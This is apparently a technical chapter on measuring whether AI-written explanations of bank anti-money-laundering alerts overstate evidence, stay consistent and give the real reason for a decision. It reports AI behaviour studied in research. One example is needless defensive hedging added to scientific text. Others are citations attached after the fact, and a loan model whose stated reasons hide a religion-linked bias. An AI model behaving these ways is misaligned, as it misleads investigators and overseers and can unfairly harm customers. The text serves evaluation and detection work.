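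Two evaluators with PhD-level training rated 30 of the claims on a five-point scale. Their chance-corrected agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62. This is encouraging, but 30 claims are too few for a precise estimate.

James and colleagues then trained smaller models to predict the scores. The best reached 0.58 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.49 for the best models without this training. The target was the average score of the eight original models, so the result measures how well the small model imitates them. If all eight make the same kind of mistake, the small model will have learned to make it too.

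In a case study, the researchers wrote several versions of a claim about how a model's internal representations move during training, and kept the evidence the same. A version with "we formally prove" scored 0.85, because the evidence was experimental and included no proof. A version with "our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The two versions also differed in what they asserted, so the verb may not explain the whole difference in scores.

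A bank could run a stricter test by changing only the verb phrase in C4. The score should fall when "proves" becomes "probably indicates", and fall again when that becomes "may indicate". If it doesn't, the scorer is responding to the topic rather than the strength of the wording.

James and colleagues also have their model write a short justification with each score, so readers can see what to change. For the "formally prove" version, the model correctly identified that phrase as the problem.

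### Why lists of hedges and boosters fail on their own

*Hedges* are words that express caution, such as "might" and "suggests", and *boosters* are words that express certainty, such as "clearly" and "proven". A program can count both against a fixed list with very little computation, but the count measures only what *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) calls linguistic certainty, not how well the evidence supports the claim. For example, "The table clearly shows nine deposits" contains a booster but R1 fully supports it, while "The owner structured the deposits" overstates the evidence without using a booster.

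A hedge can also be in the wrong place. "The owner, who may have a second restaurant, is laundering money" contains "may", but the accusation itself has no hedge. A word list can't detect most overstatements of scope or size, which often use ordinary words such as "keeps" or "dwarfed".

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, tested whether assertive wording is related to accuracy. They had models write paragraphs on 2,500 scientific concepts and used an existing tool to rate the certainty of the language. Across 15,000 paragraphs from six models, the ratings did not correlate with factual accuracy. However, the ratings varied little, with eight of the models in the wider study averaging between 4.7 and 4.9 on a scale of 1 to 6. The models also wrote from memory, without a file of records. Still, the result gives no reason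 to treat a confident tone as a sign of error or of truth.

The strength of the wording also depends on which part of a document a system retrieves. Thelwall had a language model rate how strongly different sections of about 14,000 journal articles stated the main result. In six of the eight journals, the discussion section made the weakest claim, and the abstract and conclusion made stronger ones. The ratings came from a single model, but they suggest that a scorer can miss an overstatement if the file contains only a summary that is itself too strong. If the bank's file held a one-line summary of R3 instead of the paragraph, C4 might appear to match the summary.

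A word list is still useful for finding claims to check. A program can flag any claim that contains no hedge but cites a record that has one. It would flag C4, which lacks the "may" in R3. It would also flag C2, which relies on R3 for the threshold, so a language model or a person would have to judge each flagged claim.

### Needless caution

A scorer that penalises only overstatement encourages the writing model to hedge everything. This can cause *understatement*, where a claim is weaker or narrower than the records justify. For example, "Nine cash deposits may have totalled $84,300" is weaker than R1 justifies, and an investigator who reads it will waste time checking a settled figure. Singha Roy and colleagues measure only overstatement, so this claim would probably get their best score of 1. Some of the improvement they found with fuller documents and better instructions could therefore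 come from needless hedges, although in their example the revised claim kept its main point and added relevant detail.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this error directly in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*. They define defensive writing as narrowing or questioning a claim when nothing in the writer's material supports doing so. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked 12 models to revise each one to hold up under peer review. A separate model then counted the qualifications that had no basis in the original paragraph.

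In paragraphs that analysed results, the human authors wrote 0.04 unfounded qualifications per 100 words, compared with 1.30 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.47 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were close to the human rate. None of the models added unfounded qualifications when the prompt asked only for polishing. When it asked for scientific accuracy without mentioning reviewers, GPT-6 Astra added them at about 80% of its rate under the peer-review prompt. A bank that tells its writing model to "make sure every claim is accurate" could cause the same behaviour.

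Some of the caution was justified. Two PhD students compared GPT-6 Astra's most cautious revisions with the full papers. Of 48 changes to the papers' claims, both students judged 28 warranted and 10 unnecessary. One warranted change softened a claim that input length caused a result, because the study had never separated length from other features of the data. The added qualifications were less useful. The students checked 60, from three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong.

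When Liao and colleagues deleted only the unfounded qualifications from the revised paragraphs, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10, though part of the drop may reflect other content lost in the cuts. Four human readers preferred the less defensive text. They rated GPT-6 Astra's polished paragraphs 5.75 out of 7 for ease of reading and its defensive ones 5.05, and they thought the defensive versions sounded much less certain. Four readers are too few to represent investigators in general, but the difference between their preferences and the AI reviewers' is a good reason not to let a language model's preference decide how much hedging is enough.

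Judging overstatement from a condensed version of the evidence is also unreliable. Liao and colleagues gave a judge a sheet of facts from each paper and asked it to label the paper's claims. Two PhD students who checked some of the labels agreed with nine of 12 "supported" labels but none of 12 "overstated" ones. A bank's scorer should therefore read the original records rather than a summary.

A score for wording therefore needs to be positive when an explanation overstates its evidence and negative when it understates it, with the size showing by how much. It also needs to be reported with a measure of how much the explanation asserts, because making an explanation vaguer is an easy way to raise its support score.

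### Wording and the model's own confidence

Much research on hedging examines whether a model's words match how sure the model is, rather than how strong the evidence is. Researchers often estimate the model's confidence by having it answer the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. A model that wrote "the pattern proves structuring" in all 20 runs would be expressing its confidence accurately, but C4 would still overstate R3. Conversely, a model that is poor at addition might be unsure about a total that the table clearly establishes.

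Models do not match their words to their own confidence very well either. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedges consistently, even if each does so in its own way. For each of 13 models, they calculated its average confidence when it used a given phrase, such as "I think", and tested how well that average predicted its confidence in other sentences with the same phrase. On a scale of 0 to 1, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on the same kind of task, and between 0.12 and 0.29 on a different kind. The averages for different phrases were also close together, so a change from "probably" to "possibly" often reflected little difference in confidence. Much of the apparent order in the averages came from the difference between sentences with and without a hedge.

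Further training can make a model's wording more assertive while lowering its internal confidence. Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared models trained further on scientific papers with the general models they came from. The scientific models assigned lower probabilities to their own words, a measure of internal confidence, but wrote slightly more assertively. They were also less accurate overall.

Readers also vary in how they interpret hedges. For *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Terranova, Birch and Ross asked native speakers of seven languages how sure a model seemed to be when it used various hedges. The speakers gave a lower and an upper limit for each phrase, and the average range was 22 to 29 percentage points, depending on the language. Compared with speakers of the other languages, Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest phrases as more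 confident, and Japanese speakers read the strongest phrases as less confident. An international bank therefore can't assume that readers in every office will interpret a translated "probably" as the same level of confidence.

For the bank alert, the scorer should compare C4 with R1 and R3 and ignore the writing model's confidence. The bank can also reduce variation between readers by choosing and defining a few standard phrases.

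### A fixed scale as a scoring table

Medicine has a well-established scale of this kind. GRADE is a method that reviewers of medical research use to rate the certainty of a body of evidence, and it ties each rating to a form of words. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, a review that applies GRADE, gives these examples:

- High certainty: the treatment "reduces" the risk.
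- Moderate certainty: it "probably reduces" the risk.
- Low certainty: it "may reduce" the risk.
- Very low certainty: its effects are "very uncertain".

The scale describes the size of an effect separately from the certainty of the evidence. In *There is life beyond the statistical significance*, a small effect with high certainty becomes "reduces slightly", and a large effect with moderate certainty becomes "probably results in a large reduction". Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020) developed such statements in *GRADE guidelines 26* through workshops with 80 people and a survey of 110 producers and users of medical reviews.

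Intelligence agencies use scales that match words to probabilities. In the US, Intelligence Community Directive 203 defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80% and "almost certain" as 95% to 99%. The directive separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement. Percentages suit the bank alert less well, because none of the four records gives a probability of structuring.

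A bank could adapt GRADE's approach as follows:

| Level | What the records contain | Strongest wording allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A record states the fact, or a program can calculate it from the records | A plain statement, or "shows" |
| 2 | Several independent records point to the conclusion and none points away from it | "Probably" |
| 1 | A record links the facts to the conclusion, but other explanations also fit | "May" or "is consistent with" |
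| 0 | No record supports the conclusion | "The records do not establish this" |

The scorer assigns one level to the evidence and another to the wording, then subtracts:

wording gap = level of the wording − level of the evidence

| Claim | Wording | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: Nine cash deposits totalled $84,300. | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Nine cash deposits may have totalled $84,300. | 1 | 3 | −2 |
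| The pattern may indicate structuring. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The pattern probably indicates structuring. | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| C4: The pattern proves structuring. | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| C5: The owner is laundering criminal proceeds. | 3 | 0 | +3 |

The evidence level also determines how to repair a claim. At level 1 or above, the system can replace the verb with one that the table allows. At level 0, the system should remove the claim, because even a softer version such as "The owner may be laundering criminal proceeds" would leave an accusation in the file that no record supports. The table does not apply to C6, because R4 contradicts that claim.

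GRADE's criteria can help set the level of the evidence. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists five reasons to lower a rating: risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistency, indirectness and publication bias. Most have a counterpart in a bank file. Receipts that the owner supplied carry a risk of bias, R4 is indirect evidence about March because it concerns an earlier alert, and two records that disagree are inconsistent. Publication bias, which arises because striking results are published more often, resembles the bias in a search that retrieves only suspicious records. If the software had searched for "structuring" and missed R4, the evidence for C4 would have seemed stronger than it was.

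The scorer should set the evidence level before seeing the claim, so that confident wording does not influence the rating. Deciding between levels 1 and 2 will cause the most disagreement, because it depends on whether the records are independent and whether another explanation is plausible. The bank should write down examples of each.

Where a number is available, a program rather than a language model should choose the words that describe it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine language models by giving them simulated predictions and asking them to pick from seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Each model was scored on whether its terms rose with the probabilities and whether it used the whole scale. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 and always chose the same term for the same input, but most of the others did much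 worse. When the models had to describe how uncertain a prediction was, none scored above 0.40 on the main measure, and most answers were middling terms such as "somewhat certain". Giving the models the exact figures did not help, so the difficulty was in choosing the words, not in the arithmetic.

A lookup table avoids that difficulty. The bank could decide that "slightly above" means up to 10% over the expected volume, "above" means 10% to 100%, and "far above" means more than 100%. A program would then accept "above" for the restaurant owner's 40% and reject "far above" without using a model.

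## Measuring whether the explanation is consistent in meaning

Suppose the bank's system had written: "The customer owns a restaurant. The bank closed a similar alert after the owner showed till receipts. Recommendation: investigate." R2 and R4 support the two statements, and neither is worded too strongly. But both are reasons to dismiss the alert, so the investigator can't tell whether to trust the recommendation or the reasons given for it.

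*Semantic consistency* is agreement in meaning. It fails if statements in an explanation conflict with each other, if they contradict the decision being explained, or if the system gives a different answer when someone repeats or rewords the request. A bank should measure these three failures separately because they need different tests and point to different faults. The tests don't use the records, so they work even when there is no file to check, but an explanation can pass all of them and still be false.

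### Conflicts within an explanation

A simple test is to ask an entailment classifier or a language model whether each pair of claims can be true together. Six claims make 15 pairs, and 20 claims make 190. The bank's original explanation passes this test. C6 is false according to R4, but it does not conflict with any of the other five claims.

Checking claims in pairs can miss a conflict among three claims. Suppose an explanation gives nine deposits, none above $9,800, and a total of $94,300. Any two of these claims can be true together, but nine deposits of at most $9,800 cannot total more than $88,200. A program that recalculates totals would catch this.

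Longer texts have more room for contradictions. *Lost in Stories* (2026), a study of AI-written fiction, counts consistency errors per 10,000 words so that texts of different lengths are comparable. It also measured how uncertain two models were about each next word. For both models, average uncertainty was 1.28 in the passages with errors, compared with 1.14 and 1.07 across all their text. Software could use a rise in uncertainty to choose which passages to check first, but the difference is small.

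An explanation can also be coherent because one error led to the next. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied long answers that models wrote from memory. A false claim made the next claim more likely to be false, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model tested and 1.71 in the largest. If the bank's system invented a conversation in which the owner asked how to avoid a report, the claim that the owner structured the deposits would follow naturally. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that an explanation's statements are right, although a conflict does prove that at least one of them is wrong.

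### Whether the explanation fits the decision

Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, give an example of an explanation that fails to explain the answer. When GPT-4 had to justify calling a hotel review genuine and, separately, calling it fake, it cited the amount of positive language both times.

Their measure, *prediction-explanation consistency* (PEX), uses an older statistical idea called weight of evidence. It compares how likely a model is to write the explanation for the decision it made and for the opposite decision:

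PEX = ln [ P(explanation given the decision) / P(explanation given the opposite decision) ]

A score of 0 means the explanation fits both decisions equally well. Zhao and Daumé call an explanation inconsistent if it scores below 0 and consistent if it scores above 2, meaning it is at least 7.4 times as likely under the decision as under the opposite one.

The probability of a whole passage is hard to estimate and depends on its length, so in practice they use a form that follows from Bayes' rule:

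PEX = ln(odds of the decision after reading the explanation) − ln(odds before reading it)

Suppose a model gives "investigate" a probability of 60% from the records alone, or odds of 1.5. If an explanation raises the probability to 90%, the odds become 9 and the score is ln(9/1.5), or 1.79. If the explanation about the restaurant and the till receipts lowers the probability to 30%, the score is −1.25.

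Zhao and Daumé tested three small models, all now old, on sorting hotel and product reviews into genuine and fake. The share of explanations that scored below 0 was 62% for Yi-1.5, 75% for Llama-2 and 86% for Mistral. The models sorted the reviews well after training, with F1 scores of 93% to 94%, so sorting errors do not account for the low explanation scores.

The researchers then sampled many explanations for each review and trained the models to prefer the highest-scoring ones. Average scores rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points across the three models and two sets of reviews, but three of the six averages were still below 0. The new explanations also made it somewhat easier for another model to learn to predict the decisions.

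PEX needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Zhao and Daumé tested it only on two-way decisions, so a bank choosing whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate would have to compare one option with the other two combined. The score also depends on the prompt's wording. Scores from different prompts had only a moderate rank correlation, with intervals that ran from 0.21 to 0.60, so a single score is weak evidence about an explanation.

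PEX can also reward unsupported claims, which is a more serious problem for the bank. C5, the accusation of money laundering, would probably raise the odds of "investigate" more than any other claim in the explanation. Changing "proves" to "may indicate" in C4 would probably lower the score. A bank that trained its system on PEX alone could get more accusations, so it should calculate the score only after removing claims that fail the support check.

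If the bank has no access to probabilities, it can hide the recommendation and ask a different model to guess it from the explanation. A wrong guess suggests that the explanation does not match the recommendation.

### Whether a judge's critique supports its verdict

A language model used as a scorer also explains its decisions, and its reasons can fail to match its verdicts. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges that decide whether an answer to a medical or scientific question meets a given criterion. The judge returns a verdict and a short critique, and a stronger model, the auditor, checks whether the critique supports the verdict. The critique must support every part of the criterion to justify "true", or identify at least one part that the answer fails to meet to justify "false". A critique that is too vague to justify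 either verdict counts as inconsistent.

The tests covered eight settings, made up of two judges, two answering models and two subjects. Zhang and colleagues found that:

- Critiques matched verdicts more often in seven of the eight settings when the judge gave its verdict before its critique.
- True-or-false verdicts matched their critiques more often than ratings from 0 to 10, also in seven settings.
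- Checking all the criteria in one call made the smaller judge much less consistent, while the effect on the larger judge was mixed.

Putting the verdict first may not always be best, despite the first result. A model that has already given a verdict may write a critique to fit it. Putting the verdict first also made the judges more lenient, so they correctly accepted more answers but caught fewer failures. A bank that worries most about missed faults should try both orders on its own claims.

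This check could catch a wrong verdict on C4. Suppose the scorer labels C4 "supported" and gives the reason that "R3 links deposits under the threshold to possible structuring". That reason supports "may indicate" but not "proves", so the auditor should reject the verdict.

As with explanations, the model that wrote the critique should not audit it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models write correct answers with deliberately flawed reasons, then had each judge its own reasons. The average score was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement with the original intention. GPT-4o scored 1.00, but GPT-5 scored −0.05, no better than chance at recognising reasons it had just written to be wrong.

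### Repeated runs and semantic entropy

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. *Semantic entropy* measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The calculation has three steps:

1. Run the same request several times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where *p* is the share of answers in each group:

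semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Entailment has to hold in both directions for two answers to mean the same thing, because a specific answer entails a vaguer one. "Nine deposits totalled $84,300" entails "the deposits came to more than $80,000", but not the reverse.

Suppose the bank runs its system ten times on the restaurant owner's alert. The system recommends escalating seven times, monitoring twice and dismissing once. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.80 *nats*, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. If all ten recommendations were the same, the entropy would be 0.

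| Escalate | Monitor | Dismiss | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.09 |

The third row shows a weakness of entropy. An even split between escalating and dismissing is the most worrying result for a bank, but its entropy is lower than that of the 7–2–1 split, which has a clear majority. Entropy depends on the sizes of the groups, not on how much their meanings differ, so the bank should look at the counts as well.

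Ten runs can also miss an answer. If the system dismisses the alert 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that it won't do so in any of the ten runs.

The calculation above covers only the recommendations, but runs that make the same recommendation may give different reasons. If four of the seven runs that recommend escalating rely on the deposits and three rely on the earlier alert, treating these as separate groups raises the entropy to 1.28.

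Whole explanations are harder to group because two explanations with six claims each will rarely entail each other completely. Each of the ten might form its own group, giving the maximum of 2.30, even if they differ only in minor details. Comparing individual claims is more useful. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method described in *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026), samples several answers and measures how well they agree, for example by using an entailment model to look for contradictions. If C1 appears in all ten explanations and C6 in only two, C6 deserves a closer look.

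### Rewording the request

Repeated runs show the effect of chance. *Paraphrase stability* shows whether the answer depends on how someone words the question. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, write several versions of a question with the same meaning and have the model always choose its most likely next word, which removes the randomness. The score is the share of versions that produce the most common answer:

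paraphrase consistency = number of versions with the most common answer / number of versions

If ten versions of the bank's request led to seven recommendations to escalate, the score would be 0.7. The versions must have the same meaning. "Should an investigator look into this alert?" and "Is there any reason to look into this alert?" set different standards, so giving them different answers might be correct.

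Flouro and Chadwick also show that a stable answer can be wrong. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to name the largest planet. The original model gave various answers, including Jupiter, and scored 0.20 for consistency. After they removed about a third of its parameters and retrained it, the score rose to 0.60 because six of its ten answers named the sun. The researchers work for a company that develops this compression method, and their evidence that it makes models more stable is mixed. Average consistency rose from 24% to 56% in one test but fell from 44% to 23% on a set of factual questions.

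### Why similar embeddings do not mean the same thing

Some systems group answers by comparing their embeddings, which is faster than checking every pair for entailment. But embeddings can rate "proves structuring" and "may indicate structuring" as similar even though the first is a stronger claim, and they have the same weakness with negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives the example of "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", which share a topic but have opposite meanings.

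*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) measured the embedding similarity between two versions of a long sentence about research grants, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raised it to 0.98. A bank that grouped explanations by embedding similarity could therefore count "the pattern indicates structuring" and "the pattern does not indicate structuring" as the same answer.

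This may have affected results from the bank BNY. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on seven sets of questions, grouping the answers by embedding. One set asked for summaries of financial texts, some about money-laundering enforcement, in which the names and figures were deliberately similar. In 99% of the cases where the model made something up, all the sampled answers fell into one group, so the entropy was 0. Some of those answers probably differed in a name or number that barely changed the embeddings. With GPT-5.4, ordinary semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 on this set, but a version that used the degree of similarity instead of fixed groups reached 0.75. That version did no better than chance with GPT-4.1-mini.

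### Errors that repeat every time

The main limit of repeated runs is that a model can make the same mistake in all of them. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if 15 further samples all have the same meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse. This follows almost from the definition, since answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, the score for the lowest risk of error. More worryingly, larger models made fewer errors that varied but about as many self-consistent ones.

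Common misconceptions are a typical case. On questions that people often get wrong, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), because models tend to repeat the popular answer confidently. For a bank, the belief that deposits just under the threshold mean crime could have the same effect, so the system might make the accusation in C5 in all ten runs.

Models that reason before answering are more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, changing nothing else about the models. The chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also reduced the models' errors, so it is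 still worth using, but disagreement between repeated answers is less likely to reveal the errors that remain.

Consistency could be a warning sign when choosing a model. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models that agreed more with their own earlier outputs also reproduced more mistakes from a set of physician-confirmed medical errors. This correlation covers only ten models and does not show that consistency causes mistakes, but it is a good reason not to choose a model for consistency alone.

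Chakrabarti tested whether semantic entropy also misses errors that build on earlier ones. In long answers from four Qwen3 models, he compared the first false claim in each run of false claims with those that directly followed. Average entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, which outnumbered the first ones by almost four to one. This is probably because the model builds on its first false claim as if it were true, so its uncertainty falls again. The tests did not cover text based on supplied records, so the effect may be weaker in a bank's explanations.

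A different model is more useful than more runs of the same one for catching self-consistent errors, which a model repeats across runs. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. They also trained detectors on the internal states of the model that wrote the answer, and adding a second model's internal states improved detection of self-consistent errors in every test.

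### Combining several signals

Recent detectors combine semantic entropy with other signs of uncertainty, such as the probability the model gives each word. These signs can help when a model writes the same wrong date ten times but is slightly unsure of the year each time. Pawar and colleagues compared 13 methods in 26 combinations of model and question set. Classifiers trained on both kinds of signal had the best or joint-best result in 11 combinations and came within 0.05 AUROC of the best in 20. No method was clearly ahead, because on every question set the leader's margin of error overlapped with at least one other method's. On the financial summaries, allowing a false-alarm rate of 15% instead of 5% barely increased the number of errors caught.

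Bera and colleagues report a larger gain with BEACON, a detector that combines 31 signals, including semantic entropy, paraphrase stability and whether a direct answer matches one reached step by step. Across seven question sets, it had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy alone. The 0.81 is probably too optimistic. The share of wrong answers ranged from 27% to 85% across the sets, so the detector could do well partly by identifying the kind of question. When the researchers tested each set separately, the AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.75. They also labelled answers as right or wrong by embedding similarity, which can miss a negation or a wrong figure.

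BEACON makes 28 to 30 calls to the model for each question. A version with five calls reached 0.78, so most of the benefit came from the first few calls.

### When a consistency check is worth its cost

If the records show whether a claim is true, repeated runs add little. Reading R1 once takes less work than asking for the total ten times, and it also catches a total that the system gets wrong every time. Pawar and colleagues designed their tests for situations without trusted evidence to check against, so their results do not show that semantic entropy improves a check that already uses the records.

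Checking for internal conflicts and for fit with the decision is practical for every explanation, because both checks need only the text the system has already written. They also catch faults that a support check cannot, such as a recommendation to investigate when all the reasons given are reasons to dismiss.

Repeated and reworded requests are most useful for checking the decision itself. No record in the file entails "escalate" or "monitor", and a 7–2–1 split shows that the outcome for this customer depends partly on chance. Ten runs on every alert would multiply the cost of writing explanations by ten, so the bank could start with about five and limit them to alerts where its written policy leaves room for judgement. If the runs disagree, a person should decide. Agreement should not cancel a flag from the support check, because C5 would still be unsupported even if all ten runs repeated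 it.

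## Testing whether the explanation gives the real reason

An explanation can pass every check described so far and still leave out what decided the case. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, acted as a loan officer. The model received two copies of the same application, one with an added sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. It rejected one version, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason, and a support check would probably have passed both because the ratio was in the file each time. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses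 where the decision flipped.

This matters to an auditor because correcting a stated reason has no effect if something else drives the decision. Suppose the restaurant owner sends the bank a catering contract that accounts for the high March total. If the system really escalates every customer who has had an earlier alert, it will escalate his next alert too, with another set of well-supported figures. Prediction-explanation consistency can't show whether the stated reason drove the decision either, because a reason the model finds afterwards can fit its decision perfectly.

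### Citing after the fact

A system *cites after the fact* when it produces an answer first and then finds a record that fits it. Researchers call this post-rationalisation. Systems that attach sources in a separate search do this by design, and systems that cite as they write can do it too, as in the example about Germany's capital.

Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for a faithful citation. Altering the relevant information in the cited record should change the statement or the basis for it. If adding irrelevant documents leaves the answer the same, the citation should also stay the same.

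Their 2024 experiment tested the second condition on Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of an unrelated document and ran the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% when they added the phrase to documents that the model had identified as relevant but not cited, and 55% when they added it to documents that the model had cited for something else.

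These were raw rates, with no comparison run to show how often the model would have cited the same document anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added that control:

effect of planting = share of claims that cite the doctored passage − share that cite it with nothing planted

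In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

The main test planted words in passages that the model had received but not cited. This affected 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and 2.9% on questions about web text. The control rate was zero.

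The control made the most difference for passages that the answer already cited for another claim. After planting, between 79% and 90% of the new answers cited the doctored passage somewhere. With nothing planted, the figure was 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen those passages because they were already cited. When they counted only citations for the claim in question, planting had an effect of 11% to 20%.

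The test shows that wording alone can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that the model ignored the article it cited first. The doctored passage does contain the planted words, so a model told to answer from the passages may simply be citing a place where the words in its answer appear.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None of them cited more faithfully than the original model. Two showed no detectable difference, and the third was three percentage points worse on web text. The test would probably have missed changes much smaller than seven points, and it gave the agents fixed passages, although they normally do their own searching. Still, the result makes sense, because an agent that attaches the wrong citation to a right answer gets the full reward. A bank that trains its system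 to match investigators' final decisions should not expect its explanations to become more faithful.

### Changing what a record contains

An *intervention test* changes or removes a record that the explanation relies on, reruns the system, and compares the new decision and explanation with the originals. It resembles the deletion test for scorers, but it aims to find out what the explanation-writing system used.

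Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a value, usually a year, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages. If a model then gave the false value, it had used the passages. If it still gave the original, it had answered from memory. Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify came from memory. Within one family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The four larger models gave citations for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same rate as for claims from the passages.

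A support check normally can't detect that a claim came from the model's memory instead of the record, because the two agree. Entailment classifiers did no better than chance, and the main one had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55. This was partly a weakness of the classifiers. After the researchers edited the passages, claims from memory no longer matched them, and a good classifier should have detected the mismatch.

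Running the system again for every claim takes a lot of computation, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a signal that needs less. The best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages, and had an average AUROC of 0.79. However, they mainly measured whether the model could produce the original value without the passages. One model could do so for 220 claims, yet it followed the edited passages for 191 of them. Even at the best setting, only 45% of flags were correct, so flagging did more harm than good unless missing a fault was worse than raising a false alarm.

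The main risk for the writing system, as for a scorer, is that it will recall a well-known rule, such as the one in C2, instead of reading it in the evidence. If the bank changed the threshold in R3 to $8,000, a system that reads R3 would stop writing that each deposit was below the threshold, while a system that relies on memory would still write C2 and cite R3.

### Asking the model what mattered

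Asking the model which record decided the case is simpler but unreliable. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B to name the document whose removal would change its decision most. They then removed each document in turn and found that the model was right on only 26% of 200 questions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, suggests this is because a model writes its explanation by the same process as its prediction, with no separate information about how it made that prediction.

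*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that models' explanations of their own decisions helped predict their behaviour in a classification task. The explanations contained information that an observer could not work out from the inputs and outputs alone, though some were highly misleading. A bank can therefore use the stated reasons to choose which records to change first, and rely on the reruns to test whether those reasons are the real ones.

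People may also cite evidence after they have decided. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, analysed 400 essay gradings by ten expert tutors. They reconstructed each score from the parts of the tutor's explanation. Removing the information about the marking criteria changed the reconstructed scores substantially, but removing the quoted passages hardly changed them. The tutors may still have relied on the passages in ways that the reconstruction did not capture.

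### Lowering the deposits in the bank alert

The bank's explanation gives two main reasons for escalating. The deposits were just under the reporting threshold, and their total was about 40% above the expected volume. If an auditor lowers each of the nine deposits to $4,000, they total $36,000, which is 40% below the expected volume, and none is close to the threshold. C2 is still true, because $4,000 is less than $10,000, but it is no longer a sign of structuring under R3.

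If the stated reasons are the real ones, the system should stop escalating the case and write an explanation that fits the new figures. If it still escalates, something else was enough to decide the case. The new explanation might then give a new reason, such as "regular cash deposits are a known risk", much as the loan model described the same debt in a new way. An explanation that still gives the total as $84,300 would indicate that the model did not use the new table.

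This edit removes both reasons at once, so the auditor needs two more to separate them.

| Edit | Effect on the stated reasons | Conclusion if the system still escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Nine deposits of $4,000 | Removes both | Neither reason was necessary |
| 21 deposits of $4,000 | Keeps the total high, at $84,000, but moves the deposits away from the threshold | Closeness to the threshold was not necessary |
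| Expected volume in R2 raised to $90,000 | Keeps the deposits near the threshold but makes the total normal | The high total was not necessary |

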